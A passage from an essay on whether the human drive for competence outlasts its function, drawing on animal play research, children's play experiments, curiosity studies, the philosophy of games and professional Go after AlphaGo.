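Some traits have no function to exceed. Blood is red because it contains haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, but as far as we know our ancestors gained nothing from the colour, so the redness is a by-product. Enjoying FreeCell is presumably a by-product too, since our distant ancestors didn't play cards, but it may be a by-product of a competence drive that does have a function. If the whole drive were a by-product of something else, such as a general ability to learn from rewards, it would have no function to exceed, and premise 1 of the argument from human mastery would be false.

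A drive can also waste effort most of the time and still be worth having. Suppose that practising a skill takes one unit of effort, and that one skill in a hundred later brings a benefit worth 150 units. Practising all hundred takes 100 units and brings in 150, even though 99 of the skills turn out to be useless. A child can't know in advance which skill will be useful, so practising the other 99 is part of finding it, much as the first 10,000 steps were for the agents with empty boxes. An observer can therefore learn very little from one wasted afternoon about whether the drive exceeds its function.

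This can produce waste even when the environment doesn't change. Running between the boxes increased fitness in most layouts, though apparently not all. In the other layouts, an agent may have done worse because of its reward, even though that reward was still the best choice for agents in general.

Mismatch is different because the environment changes, and a drive that was worth having in the old one persists in a new one where its effects are less useful. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an artificial example. A search produced a reward for seeing new views and for the first time in each episode that an agent picked something up, put it down, or opened or closed a door or box. On a task that involved a key and a locked door, agents with this reward had an average success rate of 0.83 over training. Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward but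 gave them an extra action that satisfied all their artificial needs at once. These agents averaged 0.14, while agents with no added reward had averaged 0.29 in separate runs.

The new agents resemble children who inherit old drives but grow up in a new environment. Late in training, they used the extra action on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random from the seven available actions. They still collected nearly all the added reward they could get, and most never learned to solve the task reliably. This was one reward on one small task, so it shows only that a useful drive can become harmful when a shortcut appears.

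Modern games may be a milder version of the same thing for people. Someone learning to throw a spear eventually gets good at it, and her progress slows. Game designers try to prevent this slowdown. Deterding and colleagues describe how designers match players with opponents of equal strength, so that each wins about half the time. A player who improves then meets better opponents, so she never sees the signs of mastery that might have ended her interest. A competence drive may be especially prone to this kind of mismatch because it specifies so little about what to be competent at.

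Calling a drive excessive describes what it does, and mismatch is one explanation of how it came to do that.

### Four senses of exceeding a function

A competence drive could exceed its function in at least four senses:

1. **After mastery:** it continues to act when the person has already learned the skill.
2. **Unpaying objects:** it attaches to things that never bring the benefit for which it evolved.
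3. **Net cost:** it lowers reproduction on balance.
4. **Known uselessness:** it persists when the person knows that the activity serves no further purpose.

Three cases show the difference between competence-seeking that serves its purpose and competence-seeking that exceeds it: a kitten stalking a piece of string, a retired surgeon who still practises tying knots, and Bob K. at his computer.

Competence-seeking can also exceed its function by continuing after mastery. The kitten is probably still learning, so this sense doesn't apply to it. The surgeon learned her knots decades ago, but skills fade without practice, so daily practice might have kept her patients safe while she was still operating. It exceeds its function only now that she has no patients. Bob K. had little left to learn about winning FreeCell, so if the drive is for learning, his continued play clearly exceeds its function.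 If the drive is for display, playing on still serves it, because each win extends his streak.

Gershman's model may explain why some people drop a goal once they have mastered it and others don't. Let V be the reward that pursuing a goal will bring, and V̂ the reward the person expects. In the simplest version, the goal's attraction is V − V̂, which is zero when she predicts the reward exactly. A more general version is αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂), where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a mastered game has V = V̂ = 1, and an unfamiliar puzzle has V = 0.5 and V̂ = 0.3. If α is 0, the game's attraction is 0 and the puzzle's is 0.2, so she tries the puzzle. If α is 0.5, the game's attraction is 0.5 and the puzzle's is 0.35, so she stays with the game.

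To show excess after mastery, researchers would have to show that a person still chose to practise after her skill had stopped improving. They would also have to ask some equally skilled people to stop practising for a while. If those people didn't get worse, the practice wasn't needed to maintain the skill.

**Objects with no use.** String gives a cat no food, but stalking it may make a kitten better at stalking mice, so it is useful as practice. The surgeon's knots are no longer useful, but they were for most of her life, so they don't qualify either. Her case may be an example of what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy, in which a former means becomes an end. FreeCell is the best candidate of the three, though someone could still argue that it trains patience or planning, or point to the rankings.

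Researchers could test the first claim by randomly assigning people to play FreeCell or do something else and comparing them on other tasks. They could test the second by comparing public games with anonymous ones, though people might still feel pride when they play anonymously. Finding no benefit in a few tests wouldn't prove there is none, but each plausible benefit they ruled out would strengthen the case for excess.

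**Net cost.** None of the three cases clearly involves a net cost. The kitten uses a little energy and runs a small risk of injury. A surgeon past childbearing age can't have fewer children because of her knots, though she might spend less time helping her grandchildren. Bob K. was already retired when he set his records. Net costs should also be rare in a stable environment, because selection would tend to weaken a competence drive that left its owners with fewer descendants, provided its strength was partly heritable. Gershman similarly points out that an animal able to find anything at all rewarding might enjoy falling off cliffs, and would not live long.

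To test whether the drive for competence reduces reproduction overall, researchers would need to compare how many surviving children people with stronger and weaker drives have. A simple comparison could mislead, because people without children have more time for hobbies. It would help to compare siblings and to measure their drive before they were old enough to have children. Even if a stronger drive led to fewer surviving children in a modern city, it might have led to more, on average, across the places people lived before.

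**Known uselessness** requires someone who can understand what an activity is for, which presumably excludes the kitten. The surgeon knows she won't operate again, but she may value feeling like a surgeon, which is a kind of purpose. The best example among the card players is StG, who dismissed a winning streak as pointless but still worked hard at the game. That was a self-deprecating remark on a message board rather than a considered judgement, though, and StG may have meant only that the streak was unimportant.

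It is also easy to confuse knowing that a hobby won't bring more grandchildren with knowing that it won't bring a skill one will ever use, admiration or company. Many people know the first and carry on because they never wanted grandchildren from their hobby. It would be more surprising if someone believed the second and still practised. An experimenter could try to create this situation by teaching people an invented puzzle, then telling them truthfully that nobody will see their results and that the puzzle will not exist tomorrow. The experimenter would measure their free-choice time on the puzzle and ask afterwards what they believed and whether they had enjoyed themselves.

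If they kept practising and said it was fun, this would show that knowing an activity is useless doesn't stop the drive. It would support only the weak conclusion, since they were still enjoying the puzzle.

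## Play in animals and children

Play is a good place to look for a competence drive that has little to do with status. A kitten stalking a piece of string is not competing for rank, and a toddler stacking blocks probably isn't either. Biologists have had surprising difficulty showing that play improves anything, including a kitten's ability to catch mice.

Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, proposed five criteria for play in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005). A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all of them:

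1. It is not fully useful in the situation where it occurs.
2. The animal does it voluntarily and finds it rewarding in itself.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for example by being exaggerated, incomplete or unusually early in life.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
5. The animal is well fed, healthy and free from stress when it starts.

Two puppies wrestling meet all five criteria for play. They aren't defending food or territory, they start again without a reward, and they bite softly. No two bouts are quite the same, and the puppies stop if a stranger frightens them.

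Burghardt's definition of play requires only that the behavior is not fully useful when it occurs, so it may still be useful later. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines play more loosely, as the willing pursuit of "seemingly unnecessary costs" for idiosyncratic ends, and "seemingly" means that the costs may be necessary after all. Calling a behavior play therefore doesn't show that it goes beyond what its function requires.

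The requirement that the animal be comfortable fits White's view of when effectance operates. Animals, including children, are much less likely to play when they are hungry, sick or stressed. In her thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Lynda Sharpe describes wild meerkats that adjusted how often they played according to their energy intake.

### Does play improve later performance?

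At the end of the nineteenth century, Karl Groos argued that play lets young animals practise skills they will need as adults. A meerkat researcher writing in Natural History explained that researchers can't test this by preventing young mammals from playing, because even in captivity that disrupts their lives so much that nobody can interpret the later differences. Most studies therefore compare animals that choose to play a lot with animals that play less. This method also has a weakness, because healthy animals probably play more and also do better for other reasons.

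Sharpe tested Groos's idea in a six-year study of 76 meerkats, reported in *Play fighting does not affect subsequent fighting success in wild meerkats* (2005). Meerkats that won more play fights did not go on to reach a higher rank, and experience of play fighting did not improve a meerkat's later fighting. In her thesis, Sharpe also looked for social benefits and found none. Meerkats that played together were no less aggressive towards each other, and play did not make them stay longer in the group or contribute more to its cooperative work. Young meerkats often leave the group with companions, but they had played no more with those companions than with similar animals they left behind.

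Differences in health can't easily explain these results, because they should have made play look more useful than it was. But Sharpe's method could miss a benefit that every meerkat received. If a meerkat learns all it can from a few hours of play fighting, and all 76 played at least that much, the most playful would fight no better than the rest.

Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, studied zoo otters that bat small stones between their paws. They compared Asian small-clawed otters, which use their paws to get at crabs and shellfish, with smooth-coated otters, which mostly eat fish. The small-clawed otters did not juggle more, and the otters that juggled most were not the quickest at food puzzles, as would be expected if juggling were practice for extracting food. Old otters juggled more than adults of breeding age, which is also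 hard to explain as preparation for adult life. However, the otters juggled more when they were hungry, so some of the juggling may have been a response to the prospect of a meal and may not count as play under Burghardt's criteria.

The encyclopedia also cites a 1980 study by the biologist Tim Caro, which similarly found that kittens raised with toys became no better at hunting than kittens raised without them. The kittens without toys could presumably still play with each other, so the study tested the value of toys rather than of play in general.

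Other studies support Groos. Robert and Johanna Fagen observed brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska and reported in *Juvenile survival and benefits of play behaviour in brown bears* (2004) that cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive to the end of their second. This remained true when they allowed for the cubs' condition and the supply of salmon, but the sample was small. Scott Nunes and colleagues found in 2004 that young Belding's ground squirrels that played more improved more in motor skills. In a later study, females that had played more as juveniles were more likely to raise a litter the following year. Among domestic pigs, females that play-fought more before weaning tended to be more successful in later contests, while males that did so tended to be less successful.

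The bear and squirrel studies measured survival and breeding, which matter directly to natural selection. But the Fagens could adjust only for differences they had measured, so an unmeasured difference in health might explain part of the link.

Play can also be deadly. Robert Harcourt (1991) reported in *Survivorship costs of play in the South American fur seal* that sea lions killed 26 pups at a colony in Peru, 22 of them while the pups were playing. Selection would tend to eliminate such a dangerous behaviour unless it, or something closely connected with it, brought a benefit. The deaths are therefore indirect evidence that play has a function, though they don't show what the function is.

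### Working for food that is already free

Animals also sometimes work for food they could get without working. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen reported that rats that had learned to press a lever for food kept pressing it even when a dish of the same food was in the cage. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading, and have since observed it in pigeons, parrots and bears, among other animals.

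Domestic cats seem to be an exception. Delgado, Han and Bain gave 17 pet cats a food puzzle and an open tray in ten half-hour sessions. The cats usually went to the tray first and ate more from it, though a few made some use of the puzzle. Cats may still have a competence drive, since they will chase string for no food, and a puzzle may not resemble anything they enjoy.

Contrafreeloading looks like a taste for using a skill, but it could also be a way to gather information. A rat that occasionally presses the lever learns whether it still works, which would be useful to know if the dish of free food were empty tomorrow. This would also explain why animals tend to contrafreeload less when they are hungry, since a hungry rat has more reason to eat now and investigate later. Both explanations predict that a well-fed rat will press the lever, so we can't tell from the pressing alone which is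 right.

### Children who make easy tasks harder

Unlike a rat that works for food it could take from a dish, a child can tell researchers whether she knows an easier way. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether children deliberately take on unnecessary effort when they play.

In Experiment 2, each of 38 children aged four and five fetched something in two rooms. In one room, the experimenter said she needed the object and asked the child to help. In the other, she suggested that the child play a game of trying to get it. Half the children fetched pencils to help and stickers as a game, and the other half did the reverse. A cup of pencils stood on a low desk, but more pencils were on the wall, some of which a child could reach only by stretching or jumping. The stickers were in a box in the middle of a carpet, where coloured dots and tape marked out a spiral path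 from the door. The parent stayed out of sight, and the experimenter either left the room or sat at the back with her head down.

Thirty-one of the 38 children took the easy route when the experimenter asked for help, but 25 took a needlessly difficult one when she suggested a game. The reported odds ratio of 7 implies that 21 children took the harder route only in the game, while 3 took it only when helping. The difference was also clear in the first task alone, where 14 of the 19 children who started with the game chose a harder route, compared with 2 of the 19 who started by helping. This means the children weren't just reacting to the contrast between the two requests.

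The result was much stronger for stickers than for pencils. None of the 19 children who fetched stickers to help took a detour, while 12 of the 19 who fetched them as a game did. For pencils, 7 of 19 children took a detour when helping and 13 of 19 did when playing, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.10). Chu and Schulz suggest that pencils on a wall may tempt even a child who is trying to help, or that children hurried more for stickers because they hoped to keep some.

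The children who chose a harder way kept to it. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall in the game reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 followed the spiral, and the other strayed for only a few steps. Some children made up extra challenges. Six went round the spiral twice and one walked it backwards. Another went round five times, and at one point took the stickers, put them back in the box and set off again.

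Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational". A utility function scores the possible outcomes of an action by their rewards and costs. For a child who only wants stickers, the best action is to walk in a straight line. A child who decides that her feet must stay on the path adopts a different utility function, and following the spiral without straying is then the efficient choice. However, the spiral was the only detour marked on the floor, so it is not very surprising that children who left the direct route followed it.

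Experiment 3 tested whether children are efficient only when they work for someone else by having them look for things they wanted themselves. These were a ball to roll down a toy ramp and a button that played music to make a puppet dance. The ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of 12 drawers on the other. The button could be on a toy with two buttons or on a toy with eight. It makes sense to start with the smaller set, since a child who opens the single drawer either finds the ball immediately or knows that it is among the 12.

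Each child first searched for one of these objects to use it. The experimenter then proposed a game of hide-and-seek with the other set of materials and asked where the child wanted to play. The table shows how many children in each experiment made the choice that took more effort. Experiment 3B repeated 3A and added three-year-olds.

| Experiment | Children | Costly choice for a practical purpose | Costly choice in play |
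|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38, aged 4–5 | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| 3A | 40, aged 4–5 | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| 3B | 40, aged 4–5 | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| 3B | 29, aged 3 | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

In both versions, four- and five-year-olds chose the larger set far more often in play than when they needed the object. But the 60% rate during play in Experiment 3A isn't reliably different from chance, so that version shows only that play removed the children's preference for the easy search. Experiment 3B is better evidence that play made children prefer the hard one.

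After each child had chosen where to play, but before the search began, the experimenter also asked which side would be easier if the child "really wanted" to find the target. About three-quarters of the four- and five-year-olds named the smaller set. Among those who had just chosen the larger set, 15 of 24 answered correctly in Experiment 3A and 21 of 30 in Experiment 3B. The 3A result is hardly better than guessing, so the evidence that children knew they were choosing the harder search comes mainly from 3B.

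Three-year-olds tended to choose the larger set for both purposes, and only 12 of 29 could say which search was easier. They may not have understood how the number of drawers affects a search, or they may have found 12 drawers irresistible. Chu and Schulz also suggest that three-year-olds may value play more than older children do, or care less about efficiency. Even so, on the eight-button toy, all eight of the three-year-olds who needed more than one press tried the buttons in order, as did 10 of the 14 older children.

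A child might also prefer 12 drawers because she wants a longer game rather than a harder one, since hide-and-seek with one drawer ends almost immediately. The hide-and-seek game also always came second, so some children may have wanted a change after an easy search.

Experiment 1 tested whether children use needless effort to recognise play in other people. Twenty-four children, aged from three to six, heard three stories about pairs of characters doing the same task. In one, a character picked up sticks from the ground while another jumped for sticks in a tree. The experimenter asked which character was playing. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two. However, Chu and Schulz acknowledge that jumping and running in circles may have caught the children's attention, and that the experimenter knew which answer the hypothesis predicted.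 They add that the children might have picked the same characters if asked who was being naughty.

They also discuss what the later experiments leave open. The instructions used the words "play" and "game", so the results may partly show what children think those words mean. The tasks were so easy that the children could only make them harder, and they might sometimes have made a difficult task easier. Children may also enjoy choosing extra effort more than they enjoy the effort itself, since few would volunteer to walk twice as far to the school bus. If the pleasure lies in choosing, these experiments concern the need for autonomy as much as the need for competence.

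### Why uncertain success is enjoyable

A search through 12 drawers also keeps a child in suspense for longer. In their 2022 paper on video games, Deterding and colleagues ask why people enjoy trying things they may fail at, since someone who only liked succeeding should prefer tasks on which success is certain. They explain this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will observe and tries to reduce its errors. A player who sets out to beat an opponent predicts that she will win. The gap between that prediction and what she sees is an error, and she reduces it as she gets closer to winning.

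According to this account, a player enjoys herself when the rate at which she reduces her errors, r, is greater than the rate she expected, r̂. Steady progress stops being enjoyable once she has learned to expect it. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) bores most adults because they already know how to force a draw and have nothing left to improve. Few people are tempted to climb a smooth pole, because they don't expect to make any progress, but a tree with low branches is more inviting.

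The account can explain the appeal of very difficult games. In "Soulslike" games, the player's character dies over and over. Players expect to fail, so even a small improvement exceeds their expectations. One player spent six hours trying to beat a single enemy and called the win the most satisfying moment in the game. In a study of these players, learning and improvement predicted positive feelings better than anything else the researchers examined.

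It can also explain games that require almost no skill. In *Cookie Clicker*, the player clicks on a picture of a cookie to earn cookies, then spends them on upgrades that produce more cookies automatically. Production grows faster and faster, and Deterding and colleagues argue that it keeps exceeding the player's expectations even though she isn't getting better at anything. If they are right, a rising number can be just as effective as learning at producing a feeling that evolved to reward learning.

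The paper offers no new data, and the theory is flexible enough to be hard to refute. When a player loses but keeps playing, a defender of the theory can say that the player learned something about her opponent. In a stricter test, researchers would ask players to predict their progress before each attempt, then check whether their enjoyment depends on how far they exceed the prediction. Bob K. would be a difficult case, since he can't have been surprised to win a game of FreeCell after winning thousands in a row.

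### Do people choose tasks by how fast they are learning?

Several experiments have tested whether people choose activities according to learning progress. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online guessing game. On each turn, a player chose one of four monster families, saw a monster from that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in a single feature, which determined the answer. The next family had a second feature that didn't matter, and in the third the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the foods were random, so there was nothing to learn.

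Everyone practised with each family and then played 250 turns. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. Everyone received a dollar regardless of performance.

Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction U of each family as

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP,

where PC is how often the player guessed correctly in her last 15 attempts, LP is how much she improved between the earlier and later parts of those attempts, and the weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. Suppose a player gets every answer right in the easiest family, half of them right in the random one, and 60% right in the third family, where her score has just risen by 20 percentage points. If she only wants a challenge, w₁ is negative and w₂ is zero, so the random family attracts her most. If she only wants progress,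 w₁ is zero and w₂ is positive, so she chooses the third family, where she is improving.

The group expecting a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, which could not be learned, while the group without instructions spent 33% of theirs on the easiest family. Choosing evenly among the four families would give 25% for each. Even without instructions, 52 of the 186 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test. Some people clearly challenge themselves when nobody asks them to, but on average the group without instructions leaned towards what they could already do.

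For more than 70% of people in each group, the model with both terms fitted their choices better than a model with only one. This shows that learning progress affects people's choices, but not that most people seek it. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups, and it varied so much between individuals that many people must have tended to leave a family when they were improving. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly looked for difficulty.

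In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues studied how people explored environments containing partly predictable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning more there. Both the progress they expected to make and novelty affected where they went next.

Progress isn't always visible in performance, however. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until she succeeds, though each failure rules out one combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studied this hidden kind of progress with a game in which 175 people chose which potions to make and searched for the right sequence of ingredients. Nobody earned anything for making a potion.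 For an unsolved potion, the researchers calculated

L = 1 − (sequences tried ÷ sequences possible),

which measures how much of the search remains. A potion with two ingredients had 12 possible sequences, so L was 0.5 after six different failures. It dropped to zero when the player found the recipe.

A model that included L explained people's choices better than one based on visible improvement, though people differed in their strategies. The game was well suited to finding this effect because every potion had one fixed recipe and the feedback was always accurate. The effect may help explain how StG could spend a day and a half on one FreeCell deal. When a player keeps failing to solve a deal, her results don't improve, but she keeps learning what doesn't work.

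### What might play be for?

*Skill practice* is the simplest explanation. The bear and squirrel studies support it, but Sharpe's meerkat studies and the otter studies do not. It also fits the children in Experiment 2 poorly, since five-year-olds already know how to walk and don't need to learn to walk in a spiral. Practice at coping with awkward situations is more plausible for animals such as crows and primates, which sometimes balance on unstable branches on purpose. But Chu and Schulz point out that as play becomes more elaborate, the gap widens between how complex it is and how much it improves general skills. According to the encyclopedia, there is also little evidence that pretend play improves children's language, social skills or self-control.

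*Information gain.* Experiments show that babies can use play to investigate things. When 11-month-olds saw a toy apparently pass through a wall, they tended to bang it, and when they saw one apparently float in the air, they tended to drop it. In a related study, babies did not investigate in this way after researchers showed them a hole in the wall that explained what they had seen. Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, found that older children explore in more varied and complex ways. They recorded 105 children, aged from almost two to 12, playing with a cooking app, and measured how far a computer could compress the record of each child's actions, since a repetitive sequence takes up less space than a varied one. But a child learns very little about stickers or carpets by walking round a spiral for the fifth time, so information gain can't easily explain all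 of children's play.

*Practice in inventing problems.* Chu and Schulz propose that play is useful because it gives people problems to think about. Adopting an arbitrary goal limits what a child has to consider and may lead her to ideas she wouldn't otherwise have had. People invent problems easily. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 98 games that people made up for a simulation of a child's bedroom. Most of the games reused familiar elements such as throwing balls into bins, but half of the 126 distinct structures the researchers identified appeared only once. People also become attached to their goals quickly. Chu (2023) reports in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* that children and adults stuck with a goal they had chosen even when an easier alternative was available.

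If this explanation is correct, play serves its function even when the games themselves are useless, because the benefit comes from learning to set and solve problems of any kind. But Chu and Schulz describe the idea as speculative, and their experiments did not measure whether playful children later had better ideas. Researchers could test this by assigning some children to invent games and others to play games with fixed rules, then giving both groups an unfamiliar practical problem.

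Some of this behavior may be a by-product of habits or more general motives. Dolphins blow bubbles to trap fish, and may blow them when there are no fish around out of habit. The link between hunger and juggling in otters could have a similar explanation. Habit is a less convincing explanation for the children's detours, since the same children usually took the direct route when they were helping. But the detours could still be a by-product of a more general motive to cause effects or set goals.

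These explanations can all be true of different kinds of play, or even of the same game. Information gain has the most direct experimental support, but mostly for play with objects that surprise or puzzle a child. It is still unclear whether arbitrary games are practice in inventing problems or a by-product. The encyclopedia mentions an adult playing solitaire as an example of play whose value is hard to identify, so this uncertainty applies to the FreeCell players as well as to the child on the spiral.

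### Has play exceeded its function?

The evidence for competence-seeking after mastery is moderate. The four- and five-year-olds could already fetch stickers but chose to complicate the task, and old otters still juggled. It is less clear that the children had mastered the complicated versions or that the otters had mastered juggling. Walking backwards round a spiral may have been new to the child who did it, and the people who returned to the easiest monsters had to fill 250 turns.

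Stones and spirals are good candidates for objects that never bring the benefit for which a drive evolved, but the otter study tested only a few possible benefits of juggling, and Chu and Schulz did not follow the children after the experiments. The evidence that play does more harm than good is weaker still. The fur seal pups show that play can be very harmful, but the bears and squirrels that played more did better.

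Many of the children who chose 12 drawers knew that one drawer would be easier to search, but knowing that a method is inefficient is different from knowing that an activity has no further purpose. Chu and Schulz suggest an experiment that would come closer to testing for the second. They predict that children would rather "clean up" pencils by putting them in a box with a hole in the bottom than in an ordinary box. If the children could also explain that the pencils would fall out, they would be knowingly pursuing a goal that achieved nothing, though presumably because they found it funny.

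## Adults who pursue skills that serve no need

In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978, Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the full definition, the player has a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the more efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there, and the golfer accepts them because they make the game possible. FreeCell fits this definition because its rules forbid sorting the cards directly into suits, which anyone could do with a real pack in a few minutes.

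A game can be useful even though its obstacles have to be unnecessary. A professional golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but she hits it with a club because that is what she is paid to do.

Suits also imagined a utopia in which nobody has any such reason. Mitchell describes it in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Technology provides for everyone's needs, and people grow tired of travelling, talking and lounging on beaches, so they turn to games. Some build houses by hand because it is difficult, and others do scientific research for its own sake. The utopia collapses when its residents begin to feel that a life of games is scarcely worth living, so they persuade themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers. They ban the computers, and carpentry and science become vital work again.

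This is a story, not evidence, and Mitchell admits to being unsure what parts of it mean. Still, it separates two motives people might have for pursuing a skill, enjoying its use and wanting it to matter to someone. Only the first would survive in the utopia.

### Goals that players pick up and put down

Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes two reasons for playing. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for what follows from it, such as money or honour. In striving play, she takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. She may value the struggle for itself or for its effects, as when someone runs marathons to stay healthy. A person can have both motives, like a poker player who enjoys difficult decisions and would also like the money.

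Nguyen illustrates striving play with his own racquetball games against his wife. They are evenly matched, and during a game he tries hard to beat her. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept, but Nguyen thinks refusing would be reasonable because the lessons would spoil the games.

Nguyen's imagined player turns down a chance to become more skilled, which makes it harder to treat all play as evidence of a competence drive. He may enjoy using the ability he has, but he doesn't want more of it if his matches would no longer be close. Nguyen adds that other striving players do have a reason to train, since games like chess and Go become more interesting as a player improves.

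Philosophers also disagree about what makes the struggle worth having. Thomas Hurka argues that difficulty is the point of games, because their rules make a simple goal harder to achieve. Nguyen replies that the rules might introduce difficulty for the sake of the experiences it produces, such as finding an elegant chess move that both escapes a trap and threatens the opponent. If Hurka is right, a harder game is better as long as people can still succeed at it. On Nguyen's account, an easy game can also be good, because feeling powerful is pleasant.

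Nguyen uses the term "disposable ends" for goals that a striving player cares about only during a game. In his example, the winner of a board game is whoever collects the most green tokens. Nobody at the table cares about the tokens before the game. During it, the prospect of stealing a rival's pile can make a player sweat, and afterwards everyone scoops the tokens into a plastic bag.

Nguyen thinks that people who play for the sake of the struggle have to forget that purpose for a while to enjoy it. During play, they don't treat winning as merely a means to the struggle. If a chess player kept in mind that she wanted a long struggle, she would have a reason to avoid checkmate. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept giving him money so that he could bankrupt him again, but most players don't prolong a game this way.

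Another answer is that the player only pretends to want to win. Nguyen replies that the goal guides her choices, makes success and failure gripping, and determines which moves were mistakes. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, points out that someone who thinks the player is pretending can accept all this. A filmgoer's heart may race during a horror film, but he doesn't run out of the cinema. Similarly, a striving player's excitement might not amount to really wanting to win, because she does little outside the game to make winning more likely.

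Camp nevertheless agrees with Nguyen that the goal is genuine, though she doubts that players separate it from the rest of their lives as thoroughly as he claims. In her experience, even absorbed players keep noticing how their friends feel, and someone who set out to enjoy the struggle often ends up just wanting to win.

The answer depends on how much of the player's life one considers. During a game, she pursues winning as if for its own sake, but over a longer period she tries to win only when doing so gives her a good game. Nguyen notes that if a party game makes the guests miserable, winning it soon seems pointless. Winning a particular game is therefore a poor candidate for an intrinsic goal. The struggle is a better candidate, at least for people who would still want it if it brought them neither health nor friends.

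### Chess and Go after machines surpassed people

Machines have made human skill at chess and Go unnecessary for finding good moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any human player. Yet Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and has since reported more than 200 million. These are registered accounts, so they include people who no longer play. The pandemic, a popular television drama and online streaming also brought in new players. The figures don't measure how many people study the game seriously, but they show that chess has kept its appeal even though computers are better at it.

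In Go, the turning point came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how professionals played before and after that match. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

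By this measure, the quality of professional play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also departed from known sequences earlier. The researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before, and subtracted its number from 60, so earlier departures score higher. These scores had tended to fall as players used up the possible openings, but they jumped after AlphaGo.

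New moves also became almost as good as the rest. Before AlphaGo, the moves that made a game new scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think that they did more. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point almost every game has reached a position neither player has seen before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent had deviated from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

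The professionals evidently kept learning after a machine had overtaken them, as we would expect if they had a competence drive. However, they also earn their living by beating one another. A professional who ignored the programs while her rivals studied them would soon have lost more games, so she had a strong reason to study whether or not she enjoyed it.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee himself retired in November 2019, at the age of 36. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). This sounds like a complaint about rank, since he was no worse at Go than before AlphaGo and had better teachers available than any earlier champion.

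Lee gave a fuller account seven years later to the Korean journalist 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had learned Go as an art, in which there should be no right answers, but players were now studying from, in effect, an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them new directions. Once he had to follow the programs and try to understand them, being a professional no longer meant anything to him. He is rather like the residents of Suits's utopia, who could still build houses but wanted other people to need the houses.

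Other causes may have contributed to Lee's retirement. He had been a professional for 24 years, and he had hinted at retirement after losing to his Chinese rival Ke Jie in March 2019, according to Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*. His explanation of the decision may also have become neater over seven years of interviews.

Lee stayed interested in learning. He told 연 that he had since written books, designed board games and taught at a university. He described this as taking on many challenges and gradually improving, even at things he wasn't good at. He also doesn't think people should stop playing Go. In The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, he said that human moves contain a player's personality and emotions, and that "the human game can continue".

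Another leading professional, Shin Jin-seo, reacted differently to the same programs. At an anniversary event in April 2026, covered in Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, he recalled finding their single-minded pursuit of victory creative and fun. He used to look for fights on the board and has tried to play more like the programs, though he warned other players not to give up their own style entirely. Two experts can therefore take very different amounts of pleasure in the same opportunity to improve. Shin was still winning titles, which may have contributed to his enjoyment.

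Lee said he left the game when he no longer got what he wanted from it, so he is not a human example of the strong conclusion.

### Skill, rank, company and income

People kept playing chess and Go after programs surpassed them partly because the programs don't compete in human tournaments. A grandmaster can still be the best human player, win prize money and meet her friends at competitions. Most club players had no hope of becoming world champion, so they lost nothing when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The popularity of chess since then shows that people can enjoy a game without being better than machines at it, but it doesn't show that they play for the sake of skill.

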